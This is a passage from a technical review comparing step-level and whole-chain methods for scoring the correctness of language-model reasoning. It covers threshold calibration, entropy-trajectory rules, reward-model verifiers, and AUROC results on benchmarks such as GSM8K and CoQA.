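Such a strict threshold misses many errors. Suppose the scores of right and wrong steps follow two bell curves of equal width whose centres are two standard deviations apart. The scorer then has an AUROC of 0.92 over steps, well above most of the untrained signals in the previous section. At a false-flag rate of 5 per cent, it catches 64 per cent of wrong steps. Lowering that rate to 0.13 per cent reduces the share caught to only 15 per cent.

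The mean avoids this growth in false alarms because random variation in the scores tends to average out over a long chain. But it can miss a single bad step. If one step in a chain of 40 scores 0.10 and the rest score 0.95, the mean is only 0.02 lower than if every step had scored 0.95.

### Correlated steps and a threshold for the whole chain

Real step scores are not independent. A scorer may rate every step of an unfamiliar kind of problem as uncertain, or odd notation used throughout a chain may shift all of its scores. If the scorer always flagged either every step of a chain or none, the false-alarm rate would stay at 5 per cent however long the chain was.

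Partial correlation usually gives a result between those for independent and fully correlated errors. Suppose half of the problems are easy, with a false-flag rate of 1 per cent per step, and half are hard, with a rate of 9 per cent. The average is still 5 per cent. Over 40 correct steps, 33 per cent of the easy chains and 98 per cent of the hard ones get a flag. That averages to 65 per cent, compared with 87 per cent if every step had a 5 per cent rate. The false flags also fall mostly on hard problems, so a user who discards every flagged chain loses nearly all the correct chains on those problems.

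If each of n steps has a false-flag rate of a, the chance of at least one false flag in the chain is at most n × a, however the step scores are correlated. A per-step rate of 0.05 / 40, or 0.125 per cent, therefore keeps that chance at or below 5 per cent for a 40-step chain. When the scores are strongly correlated, this rate is stricter than necessary, and a higher one would catch more errors while staying within the 5 per cent limit.

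A better approach is to set the threshold from whole chains, as Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do. Their method first turns the scores up to step t into a measure of suspicion:

Mₜ = p(scores so far | wrong final answer) / p(scores so far | right final answer)

A value of 4 means that this sequence of scores is four times as likely in a chain that ends in a wrong answer as in one that ends in a correct answer. For each step number, a simple classifier estimates the ratio from all the scores up to that point, so the ratio can reflect their order and correlation.

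The system raises an alarm if Mₜ exceeds a threshold at any step, which happens exactly when the chain's highest Mₜ exceeds it. Sadhuka and colleagues therefore take calibration chains known to end in right answers, record the highest Mₜ in each, and set the threshold so that only the desired share of these values exceed it. The method does not assume that steps are independent, and works for chains of varying length. They add a safety margin because the number of calibration chains is limited. To be 95 per cent confident of a false-alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, the method needs at least 59 chains with right answers. With fewer, it never raises an alarm. The guarantee also assumes that new chains resemble the calibration chains.

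The researchers tested two tool-using agents and Claude Sonnet 4 on six datasets. The table shows the results on HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, with a permitted false-alarm rate of 0.40.

| Rule | False-alarm rate | Share of wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flag if the verifier's score ever falls below 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.84 |
| Same scores, threshold set on each chain's worst score | 0.12 | 0.36 |
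| *E-valuator* | 0.31 | 0.78 |

Recalibrating the verifier's scores did not reliably solve the problem either. Calibration does not limit how many successful chains have a score below 0.40 at some point. These tests count any flag on a chain with a correct final answer as a false alarm, even if the flag caught a real error that the agent later repaired.

### Rules that use the order of the steps

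The minimum, product and mean of the step scores do not depend on their order. But an early error can affect every later step, and a doubtful passage may be harmless if a successful check follows it. Several methods therefore update a running estimate after each step.

The simplest is a weighted moving average. Mao and Venkat (2026), in *Recurrent Confidence Chain*, first compute a confidence qᵢ for each step by averaging token probabilities, leaving out tokens with weak attention links to the previous step. They then update the chain's confidence pᵢ:

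pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁, with p₁ = q₁

The weight δ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly earlier scores lose influence on the estimate. With δ = 0.4 and chain A's scores used as qᵢ, the estimate falls from 0.99 to 0.75 at the doubtful third step, then recovers to 0.85 and 0.88. Chain B ends at 0.87, almost the same as chain A. The recovery is appropriate if the model has corrected itself, but the effect of an uncorrected error fades too.

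Mao and Venkat tested the method on mathematics questions from the Gaokao, China's university entrance examination, and on CLadder, a set of causal reasoning questions. With Qwen3-8B on the mathematics questions, the method had an expected calibration error of 3.6 per cent, compared with 14.0 per cent for average token probabilities and 10.1 per cent for the best alternative. It also had the lowest error in two of the other three combinations of model and dataset. In the third, Gemma3-12B on CLadder, its error was 11.0 per cent and a competing method's was 10.1 per cent. The best values of δ varied with the model and dataset but mostly lay between 0.2 and 0.6. Mao and Venkat measured the quality of the probabilities but did not report an AUROC, so their results do not show whether the method is better at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

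A hidden Markov model treats the correctness of each step as an unseen state that can change from one step to the next and influences the score that the user sees. Saravanakumar, Wesenie and colleagues, in *Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought*, apply this idea to reasoning chains. An example with invented numbers shows how the estimate changes. Suppose that before the scorer rates a step, the probability that the reasoning is sound is 0.90, and that the scorer flags 10 per cent of sound steps and 60 per cent of unsound ones. After a flag, Bayes' rule gives

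P(sound | flag) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.10 × 0.60) = 0.60

Suppose also that sound reasoning goes wrong at the next step 5 per cent of the time, and that the language model repairs unsound reasoning 10 per cent of the time. Before the next step is checked, the probability that the reasoning is sound is 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.61. If the step gets no flag, the probability rises to 0.78, still below the original 0.90. One flag therefore lowers confidence in later steps that look fine on their own. The repair probability determines how easily confidence in a self-correcting chain recovers, and setting it to zero would mean assuming that no chain ever corrects itself.

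*Probabilistic Chain-of-Thought* uses the forward–backward algorithm, which also draws on later steps to estimate earlier ones. This can improve the earlier estimates, but it requires waiting for the later steps. On MATH and GSM8K, Saravanakumar and colleagues report a 76 per cent lower expected calibration error than the best simple rule. They also prove that, if the hidden Markov model describes the chain correctly, using its probabilities to decide when to reconsider an answer works better than applying a threshold to raw scores.

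More accurate probabilities of success do not necessarily rank chains better. *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (2026) updates the probability that a chain will succeed, using only the evidence available so far. With numerical scores alone, the method often improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. Improving AUROC, which measures how well the probabilities rank successful chains above failed ones, required other evidence, such as phrases in which the model checks its own work. With such evidence, AUROC rose by up to 0.11 on hard mathematics.

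### The shape of uncertainty along a chain

Another approach describes the whole curve of uncertainty and trains a classifier on the description. Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) call this description an uncertainty trace profile in *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*. They measure uncertainty at every token in three ways: entropy, the variance p(1 − p) of the chosen token's probability p, and the sensitivity of that probability to small changes in the model's weights. They compute each measure for the next token and for the eventual answer, which gives six curves. They summarise each curve with five numbers: its average in the early, middle and late parts of the chain, its slope, and how closely it follows a straight line.

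The classifier learns to predict from these 30 numbers whether a chain's final answer is right. The table compares the AUROC of its logistic regression version with that of average self-certainty over the whole chain.

| Model | GSM8K, profile | GSM8K, self-certainty | ProntoQA, profile | ProntoQA, self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.783 | 0.491 | 0.799 | 0.566 |
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 0.758 | 0.566 | 0.550 | 0.549 |
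| Qwen 2.5, 0.5B | 0.807 | 0.689 | 0.519 | 0.565 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B | 0.786 | 0.703 | 0.672 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 3, 0.6B | 0.727 | 0.728 | 0.657 | 0.611 |

On GSM8K, the profile is well ahead of self-certainty for four of the five models, with an AUROC of up to 0.807. On ProntoQA, a set of small logic problems, it is close to chance for two models. The profile has an advantage in this comparison because the researchers trained a separate classifier for each model and dataset, whereas self-certainty needs no training. Uncertainty tends to fall more steeply and less linearly in correct chains than in incorrect ones.

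Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that errors can be detected early, because they reached an AUROC of 0.801 on GSM8K using only the first 300 tokens. But 300 tokens may cover most of a grade-school solution. Cochran found that all 50 chains in a sample from Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K finished within 600 tokens.

### Does steadily falling entropy predict a right answer?

In March 2026, Zhao's *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* proposed a rule that needs no training. A chain passes if Hₖ₊₁ ≤ Hₖ + 0.01 at every step, where Hₖ is the entropy of five answers sampled after step k. The sampled answers must therefore never become noticeably more varied from one step to the next.

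The rule detects wavering between answers, so it misses mistakes that a model makes without wavering. In the pens chain, the entropy over answers fell after the incorrect subtraction, so a chain like it can pass with a wrong answer.

In a pilot with Qwen2.5-7B on 300 GSM8K problems, passing chains were right 68.8 per cent of the time and failing chains 46.8 per cent, a gap of 21.9 percentage points. Three further runs with different random seeds gave smaller gaps, of 5.2 to 13.8 points. The total fall in entropy from the first step to the last did not predict correctness, and Zhao concluded that the shape of the curve matters instead.

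The pilot also compared the rule with sampling whole solutions. The rule passed the chains for 73.7 per cent of problems, and accuracy on those problems was 68.8 per cent. Sampling three complete chains per problem and keeping the same share of problems, ranked by agreement between the answers, gave 70.6 per cent accuracy. Sampling also used fewer tokens, about 830 per problem compared with an estimated 1,500 for the rule.

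Cochran's preregistered reproduction, published in September 2026, used the complete GSM8K and MATH-500 test sets. The table compares its results with Zhao's full-scale results for the same model, Qwen2.5-7B.

| Study | Benchmark | Chains that pass | Accuracy if passed | Accuracy if failed | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao | GSM8K | 68.1% | 93.2% | 81.7% | 11.5 |
| Cochran | GSM8K | 56.3% | 88.8% | 79.2% | 9.6 |
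| Zhao | MATH-500 | 27.0% | 63.7% | 30.4% | 33.3 |
| Cochran | MATH-500 | 14.6% | 74.0% | 46.5% | 27.5 |

The gaps are similar despite differences in sampling temperature and in the rule for cutting steps, which affects how many chains pass. Cochran also found positive gaps for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on both benchmarks. The evidence for the claim about the size of the fall was weaker. For Qwen2.5-7B, the total fall was again unrelated to correctness on GSM8K, with a rank correlation of −0.02, but the correlation was 0.41 on MATH-500.

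The rule, which fails a chain for a single rise in entropy, was almost useless for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model trained to write long reasoning chains. Only 17 of its 1,319 GSM8K chains and 3 of its 500 MATH-500 chains passed. Entropy has more chances to rise in a longer chain, and Cochran's 600-token limit also cut off many of this model's chains before they reached an answer. The number of rises still predicted correctness on both benchmarks.

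### The entropy at the last step

Cochran also tested a simpler rule that uses only the entropy at the last measured step. This rule predicted correctness with a higher AUROC than the pass-or-fail rule in all eight combinations of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Pass or fail | Number of rises | Last-step entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 0.591 | 0.620 | 0.606 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 0.569 | 0.690 | 0.771 |
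| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 0.589 | 0.596 | 0.612 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH-500 | 0.601 | 0.641 | 0.701 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 0.667 | 0.700 | 0.728 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 0.568 | 0.675 | 0.774 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GSM8K | 0.514 | 0.562 | 0.812 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, MATH-500 | 0.502 | 0.599 | 0.786 |

A pass-or-fail rule is at a disadvantage here because it cannot rank chains within either group. The number of rises takes more values, yet last-step entropy outperforms it in seven of the eight combinations. This suggests that uncertainty at the last step is more informative than how it changed along the way. It also explains why the total fall, which is the first entropy minus the last, can predict correctness.

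However, Cochran used the same five samples to compute the last entropy and to decide whether the chain was correct. Cochran graded the most common answer among the five, not the one written in the chain. If all five samples give 11, the entropy is zero. If they give 11, 11, 13, 12 and 18, the entropy is 1.33 nats and 11 is the most common answer with only two samples, so another five might well have produced a different one. High entropy therefore goes with an unreliable most common answer, even if the chain itself reaches the right result. Part of the AUROC measures how strongly the samples agreed on the graded answer rather than how well entropy detects faulty reasoning.

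To estimate the size of this effect, Cochran reran Qwen2.5-7B on 100 MATH-500 problems and kept the full chains. The chain's own answer and the majority answer received the same grade on 85 per cent of the problems. With the chain's own answer as the target, the AUROC of last-step entropy fell from 0.772 to 0.698, while the pass-or-fail rule stayed at 0.541 and the number of rises at 0.660. Last-step entropy still clearly beat the pass-or-fail rule, but its lead over the number of rises shrank from 0.112 to 0.038, which is too small to be conclusive with 100 problems. The chains from the main experiment were not kept, so the other seven combinations have no such correction.

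## Both methods tested on the same answers

A combining rule turns step-level scores into one number per chain, so researchers can compare step-level and whole-chain scoring on the same answers. Mavi and colleagues did this in November 2025 with seven scorers and two tasks. On dialogues, step-level scoring did better than whole-chain scoring with every scorer. On mathematics problems, the result depended on the scorer and on what counted as a failure.

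### Seven scorers on two tasks

The answers came from Llama-3.2-11B, an open model that the researchers fine-tuned for each task. At each step of a GSM8K problem, the model wrote a formula, sent it to a calculator program, and continued from the result. The problems take 5.1 steps on average. In the other task, CoQA, the model answered a series of questions about a passage, and later questions often depended on earlier ones. Each answer counts as a step, and a dialogue has 13.5 steps on average.

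GPT-5 labelled the steps and the complete responses by comparing them with reference solutions. The researchers checked 100 samples from each dataset by hand and agreed with more than 96 per cent of its labels.

Three of the scorers are models prompted to output a confidence: the agent itself, Llama-3.2-11B without the fine-tuning, and GPT-4.1-mini. Self-certainty uses the agent's token probabilities. The remaining three need training. The regression model is a Llama-3.2-11B that outputs a single number instead of text, the activation probe reads the agent's internal state at the last token, and the preference model learns to rank right solutions above wrong ones. Mavi and colleagues abbreviate the preference model as PRM, but it is not a process reward model. On GSM8K they ran it only on complete solutions, because training it on steps would have required a corrected version of every wrong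 step.

The table gives the AUROC for detecting errors. For GSM8K, the target here is an error in the reasoning, not a wrong final answer.

| Scorer | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, by step | CoQA, whole | CoQA, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Regression model | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
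| Preference model | 0.450 | – | 0.381 | 0.493 |
| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Activation probe | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

The step-level regression model is the best scorer on both tasks. To catch 90 per cent of the errors on GSM8K, the regression model wrongly flags 31 per cent of correct items when it scores each step and 44 per cent when it scores the whole chain. On CoQA the figures are 17 and 73 per cent. Mavi and colleagues also tried step-level regression on a private set of questions about real patients' clinical notes and obtained an AUROC of 0.940.

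On GSM8K, step scoring helps three of the six scorers tested both ways and hurts the other three. GPT-4.1-mini loses the most among the models that read text. It also gives many failures its highest confidence score, so unless it flags every answer, it can catch at most 81 per cent of failures when it reads complete solutions and 48 per cent when it scores steps. A likely reason for the drop is that a model that is good at mathematics can solve a grade-school problem itself and compare its answer with the solution's final answer, which it cannot do when it sees only the first two lines. The weaker Llama judge gains from step scoring, perhaps because it has less to check at a time.

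Self-certainty does worse than guessing when it scores steps on GSM8K. Mavi and colleagues suspect that the calculator's results, which enter the agent's text at every step, distort the token probabilities. The activation probe reads only the last token and does not have this problem.

### Wrong answers and flawed reasoning

The advantage of step scoring nearly disappears for the best step-level scorer when the target is the final answer on GSM8K. The regression model's AUROC is 0.869 on whole solutions and 0.872 by step, a difference of 0.003, down from 0.064. GPT-4.1-mini scoring whole solutions now performs best.

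The agent also reached the right answer by flawed reasoning in 60 of 879 test cases. The last two columns show how many of these cases each scorer flagged, calculated from the reported shares.

| Scorer | Final answer, whole | Final answer, by step | Flawed cases flagged, whole | Flawed cases flagged, by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 0.560 | 0.559 | 3 | 0 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 0.590 | 0.669 | 8 | 24 |
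| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.895 | 0.662 | 30 | 18 |
| Regression model | 0.869 | 0.872 | 22 | 36 |
| Self-certainty | 0.658 | 0.342 | 8 | 13 |
| Activation probe | 0.605 | 0.738 | 10 | 16 |

When the target is the final answer, a correct flag on one of these 60 chains counts as a false alarm. The regression model's two sets of results are consistent with this. It flags 14 more of the flawed chains when it scores each step than when it scores the whole chain, but it loses most of its lead when such flags count as false alarms. With the final answer as the target, its expected calibration error is also higher by step (0.144) than for the whole chain (0.075), though its false-positive rate at 90 per cent recall is still lower (0.37 against 0.44).

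Mavi and colleagues count the flawed chains each scorer flagged but do not report how many sound chains it flagged at the same threshold. This weakens the counts, because a scorer that flags more chains of every kind will also catch more flawed ones. They also do not test localisation, so a step-level scorer gets full credit for a flawed chain even if it flags the wrong step.

The figure of 60 chains with a right answer but a wrong step is hard to reconcile with the agent's accuracy. Mavi and colleagues report that 65.6 per cent of its GSM8K answers and 47.6 per cent of its steps are right. If the second figure counts chains in which every step is right, at least 18 per cent of chains, or 158 of 879, must have a right answer and a wrong step. If it counts individual steps, 60 still seems too low. About 59 per cent of chains would then have a right answer and no wrong step, so the other chains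 would have to be more than one and a half times as long on average, even if every step in them were wrong. The figures may come from different parts of the test data. Taken at face value, the 60 cases are about one in ten of the right answers.

### What the dialogue result depends on

The task itself explains much of the large gains on CoQA. A dialogue fails if any of its answers is wrong, so a whole-chain scorer has to reflect one bad answer among a dozen good ones in a single number. An early slip in a GSM8K solution usually changes the final result, where a scorer can detect it, but the third answer in a dialogue can be wrong while the thirteenth is right, because they answer different questions. Since the steps in CoQA are separate short answers, scoring them one at a time is close to ordinary answer scoring. The CoQA results are therefore better evidence about long conversations than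 about chains that lead to one conclusion.

Step-level scorers also have an advantage in training. A dialogue of 13 turns provides 13 labels for a step-level scorer and one for a whole-chain scorer. When training the step-level scorers, the researchers also replaced the agent's earlier answers with correct ones, so each label concerned only the latest answer. The extra labels cannot explain the whole effect, because scorers without training gained too. The gain was 0.12 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.33 for self-certainty, both untrained, compared with 0.26 for the trained regression model.

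The combining formula also has a mistake. It takes the minimum of the failure probabilities, but Mavi and colleagues want to flag a response if any step's score exceeds the threshold, which requires the maximum. The mistake is probably only in the text. If the experiments had used the minimum, one wrong answer in a long dialogue would hardly have affected the score, and an AUROC of 0.952 for complete dialogues would have been very hard to reach.

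A more serious uncertainty is what the step-level results on CoQA measure. The formula suggests one combined score per dialogue, but Mavi and colleagues do not say whether they graded whole dialogues or single answers. If they graded single answers, the two CoQA columns describe different items and are not comparable. The final-answer results on GSM8K do not have this problem, since only a complete solution has a final answer. In those results, the regression model's two versions tie.

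### Why 16 per cent of dialogues are fully right

The agent answered 81.2 per cent of CoQA questions correctly but got only 16.1 per cent of dialogues fully right. Mavi and colleagues explain the gap by wrong answers that cause further wrong answers. But if errors were independent, the gap would be even larger. The chance of 13.5 right answers in a row would be

0.812^13.5 ≈ 0.06

or 6 per cent. The wrong answers must therefore cluster, with many in some dialogues and none in others. Errors that cause further errors would produce such clusters, because for a given total of wrong answers they leave more dialogues untouched.

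Two simpler causes would have the same effect. Dialogues differ in length, and short ones are much more likely to be free of errors. If half had 7 turns and half had 20, the average would still be 13.5, but independent errors would leave 12 per cent of dialogues fully right. Passages also differ in difficulty. If every dialogue had 13.5 turns, an accuracy of 90 per cent on half of them and 72.4 per cent on the rest would leave 13 per cent fully right. The 16.1 per cent therefore doesn't prove that mistakes spread from one turn to the next.

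Clustering matters to anyone who multiplies step scores. A scorer that gave every CoQA answer a confidence of 0.812 would be perfectly calibrated over answers, but the product for a dialogue of average length would be 0.06, well below the share of dialogues that succeed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, note more generally that calibrated step scores do not guarantee a calibrated score for the whole run. They found that step errors are linked in real agents too, in experiments with four models and runs of up to 50 steps. Averaging over all runs could also hide overconfidence that appeared only late.

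### Longer tasks with one final answer

In a newer test, Li, Yu and colleagues (*Last Step Matters*, 2026) had five open models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, answer research questions by searching the web. Each question has one final answer, as in GSM8K, but the questions are much harder. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 at every step, and runs averaged 13.5 to 31.6 steps, depending on the benchmark.

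The confidence stated at the last step predicted whether the answer was right with an average AUROC of 0.85. The mean, minimum and maximum over all steps did no better, and neither did the mean of the last three or five steps. An agent can see its earlier work when it states its last confidence, so that confidence resembles a whole-chain score even though it comes from one step.

Halfway through a run, the stated confidence had an average AUROC of only 0.60, and the lowest confidence so far had one of 0.62. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online, agents abandoned their line of search an average of 8.5 times per run. Early doubt was often about a search that had no bearing on the eventual answer. Like the GSM8K results, this gives little reason to combine step scores when the only goal is to judge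 whether the final answer is right.

### An early mix of steps and votes

Researchers had already compared the two levels as ways of choosing an answer. In *Towards A Unified View of Answer Calibration for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) sampled ten chains per question from GPT-3.5 in June 2023. Their step-level method, self-verification, checks the intermediate results and picks the chain with the most verified steps. Their chain-level method, self-consistency, takes a majority vote using only the final answers, so it is not a whole-chain scorer in the usual sense.

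They also combined the two. If nᵢ of N chains share the answer of chain i, and mᵢ of its M steps pass verification, the chain's score is

Dᵢ = α · nᵢ/N + (1 − α) · mᵢ/M

Suppose six of ten chains answer 13, but the best of them has only one of its three steps verified. Three other chains answer 11, and one of these has all three steps verified. With α = 0.5, the scores are 0.47 for 13 and 0.65 for 11, so the system answers 11. With α = 0.8, they are 0.55 for 13 and 0.44 for 11, so it answers 13.

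| Method, accuracy in per cent | GSM8K | SVAMP | MultiArith | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One chain | 80.2 | 78.2 | 97.7 | 74.8 |
| Step verification | 82.3 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 74.0 |
| Majority voting | 87.1 | 84.4 | 98.2 | 75.3 |
| Both | 88.3 | 86.8 | 99.0 | 75.2 |

Voting was clearly better on GSM8K, and step verification was slightly better on SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems. On CSQA, which tests common sense, verification did worse than a single chain. Deng and colleagues suggest that a reasoning step on CSQA can be true but irrelevant to the question. Combining the methods gained about one point over the better method on GSM8K and SVAMP. Some of this gain may come from tuning α, because the researchers compared its values on the same questions.

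Step verification had a large advantage when the prompt contained irrelevant worked examples. On SVAMP, accuracy fell to 29.5 per cent with one chain, compared with 43.9 per cent with voting and 66.6 per cent with verification. On MultiArith, voting reached 40.7 per cent and verification 75.0 per cent. Verification can succeed with a single good chain among the ten, whereas voting works only if the right answer is the most common one.

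### Adding the steps to an answer score

Later methods use the steps to improve one confidence score for a single chain. Zhang and Zhang (2025), in *CoT-UQ*, start from scores that consider only the final answer. The model first picks out the keywords in each of its steps and rates their importance for the answer from 1 to 10. If keyword j has probability pⱼ and importance tⱼ, the new confidence is

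c = Σⱼ tⱼpⱼ / Σⱼ tⱼ

Suppose the model gives its final answer of 13 pens a probability of 0.99, but the keywords in its reasoning have probabilities of 0.98 for 90, 0.97 for 35 and only 0.55 for the incorrect 65. If 90 and 35 each have an importance rating of 5 and 65 has a rating of 10, the weighted average drops the confidence to 0.76. Without the ratings, it would be 0.83. If the model had been sure of the 65, the keyword probabilities would not have exposed the error.

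When the score was the lowest token probability within the answer or keyword, AUROC for Llama-3.1-8B rose from 0.55 to 0.63 on GSM8K and from 0.57 to 0.70 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require several linked facts. The 0.70 was the method's highest value in any test. The gains show that the steps contain information that the answer's probability lacks. Because the original scores ignore the chain, this comparison can't establish whether scoring steps is better than scoring the whole chain.

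Zhang and Zhang also gave the model the steps or keywords and asked whether its answer was true. Keywords worked better in question answering, where complete steps contain much irrelevant text. Complete steps worked better in mathematics, where keywords sometimes did worse than giving the model no extra information, since a keyword such as "65" means little without its calculation. The researchers chose the variant for each kind of task after seeing these results, which makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Removing the importance ratings lowered the AUROC.

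ChainUQ, which Yu and colleagues published in September 2026, first uses a small trained network to estimate whether the conclusion is right. The network reads the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B, with the tokens of the conclusion marked. A separate stage then adjusts this estimate using evidence from the steps. Its inputs include token probabilities, the number of steps and verdicts on each step from a larger model, Mistral-Small-24B.

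In one example, Llama correctly answers that the band Dashboard Confessional has more members than World Party. The first stage gives this answer a confidence of 0.09. The judge approves all four steps, and the second stage raises the confidence to 0.998. In another example, Llama answers "leadership" to a question about whom the holders of a fellowship should be able to lead. The judge rejects the last two of four steps, and the confidence falls from 0.65 to 0.10.

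Yu and colleagues' ablations remove parts of the first stage, so they do not isolate what the steps add. That is better judged by comparing the full second stage with isotonic regression, a standard method that rescales the first estimate without using the steps. The table gives the Brier score, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Rescaling only | With evidence from the chain |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.157 | 0.049 |
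| MuSiQue | 0.224 | 0.159 |
| bAbI | 0.197 | 0.148 |
| StrategyQA | 0.111 | 0.109 |

The improvement on HotpotQA is very large, but the judge may account for much of it. The judge is three times the size of the model it checks, and it is given the source passages and the conclusion along with the steps, so its verdicts on the steps can reflect its assessment of the answer. The judge also labels answers right or wrong on the first three datasets, though it is given the reference answer for that task. On StrategyQA, where a program compares yes-or-no answers with the reference, the gain almost disappears. The same contrast appears with three other models. StrategyQA may leave less room for improvement, so a test with labels from an independent source is needed to settle how much the steps contribute.

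### Adding a step score to a whole-chain score

*Global-Local Confidence Fusion for Hallucination Detection in Mathematical Reasoning Task* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, AAAI 2026) presents ConfFuse, which combines a whole-chain scorer with a step-level one. The whole-chain scorer is Qwen3-8B, trained to read a complete chain, write an analysis of it and state a confidence between 0 and 1. It was trained on 55,425 pairs of analyses with opposite verdicts. In each pair, the preferred analysis came from a larger model that had seen the reference solution, and the other came from a very small model that had not.

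The step scores come from an existing process reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. If g is the whole-chain confidence and c₁, …, cₙ are the step scores, the combined score is

C = λg + (1 − λ) · min(c₁, …, cₙ)

The researchers set λ to 0.75 and flag a chain if C is below 0.5. With these values, a chain with a whole-chain confidence above 2/3 passes even if its worst step scores zero, and one below 1/3 is flagged even if every step scores 1. The lowest step score affects the result only between those values. This keeps many self-correcting chains from being flagged. If the pens chain repairs its subtraction and gets a whole-chain confidence of 0.95, C is still 0.73 with a lowest step score of 0.05.

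Both methods predict whether the reasoning contains an error, and GPT-4o provides the labels. The table gives the AUROC on four sets of school-level mathematics problems, with the first two sets pooled.

| Scorer | GSM8K and MathQA | ASDiv | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process reward model, 7B | 0.880 | 0.936 | 0.941 |
| Qwen3-8B on whole chains, untrained | 0.878 | 0.934 | 0.947 |
| Qwen3-8B on whole chains, trained | 0.924 | 0.961 | 0.969 |
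| Trained Qwen3-8B and process reward model | 0.936 | 0.967 | 0.978 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on whole chains | 0.942 | 0.957 | 0.970 |

Here whole-chain scoring does better than step scoring at finding flawed reasoning, the opposite of what Mavi and colleagues found with their regression model. Mavi and colleagues' comparison is fairer because they used the same base model at both levels. Zhang and colleagues trained the whole-chain scorer on chains from the same kind of reasoning model as those in the test, but used the process reward model without further training. They also argue that existing process reward models handle self-correction badly, which would be a particular disadvantage on these chains.

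Adding the step scores to the trained 8B model raises its AUROC by only 0.006 to 0.012. Zhang and colleagues chose λ using results from two of the three test sets, so the reported gain may be slightly too high. A 1.7B whole-chain model benefits more. Its AUROC on GSM8K and MathQA rises from 0.842 to 0.898, which is also higher than the process reward model's alone.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that combining the methods does little for models without the special training. Their results support this for the untrained 8B model, whose F1 on GSM8K and MathQA rises from 0.8047 to 0.8050. But the untrained 1.7B model improves from 0.682 to 0.723, a larger gain than either trained model gets. Step scores seem to help most when the whole-chain scorer is weak. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model that evaluates whole chains without step scores, matches or beats the trained 8B model on two of the three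 test sets. On GSM8K and MathQA, it also beats the combination.

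## Trained verifiers that score steps or whole solutions

A trained verifier is usually a language model trained further to judge solutions. An ORM and a PRM can start from the same model, so researchers can compare them while changing little else. The usual test is best-of-N selection. A generator writes N solutions to each problem, the verifier scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. The verifier's accuracy on this test is the share of problems for which the returned solution has the right final answer.

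### Scores and written checks

To train a scoring ORM, researchers sample many solutions and give each a label y, which is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The model outputs a probability p for the complete solution, and training minimises the cross-entropy

ℓ(p, y) = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

A scoring PRM outputs a probability pₜ after each step and needs a label zₜ for each. Training averages the same loss over the steps up to T′, the first wrong step (or the last step if none is wrong):

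L = (1/T′) Σ ℓ(pₜ, zₜ), for t = 1, …, T′

For the pens chain with the false subtraction, the ORM gets a single label, 0. The PRM gets 1, 1 and 0 for the first three steps and no labels for the last two. The ORM that Lightman and colleagues trained predicts the final outcome at every token, but only its last prediction counts as the solution's score.

Other verifiers write out a check before they give a score. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trains a writing ORM and a writing PRM. The writing ORM discusses the solution and then answers "Yes" or "No" to whether the answer is correct. Its score is the probability of "Yes", rescaled as in P(true) and averaged over 10 or 16 separately written checks. The writing PRM gives a verdict on each step, stops at the first one it considers wrong, and then answers "Yes" or "No" for the solution.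 The writing ORM is also prompted to check the solution step by step, but only the PRM has to give a verdict on each step.

Nobody has reference texts for such checks, so Lee and colleagues had the open model QwQ-32B write them. For the ORM, they kept a check if its final verdict matched the solution's label. For the PRM, they kept a check only if every step verdict up to the first error matched that step's label.

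### Grade-school problems in 2022

Uesato and colleagues compared outcome reward models (ORMs) and process reward models (PRMs) for scoring GSM8K solutions. A 70B generator wrote 96 solutions per problem. The ORM learned from final answers. For the PRM, people marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions, which gave 9,856 step labels. The system added up the scores of solutions with the same answer, chose the answer with the largest total, and returned the highest-scoring solution that gave it.

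One generator learned from complete human solutions, and another learned from its own solutions that reached the right answer. The last column covers only problems where the final answer was right.

| Generator learned from | Selection | Wrong final answer | Wrong step behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human solutions | Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
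| Human solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own right answers | Majority voting | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Its own right answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |

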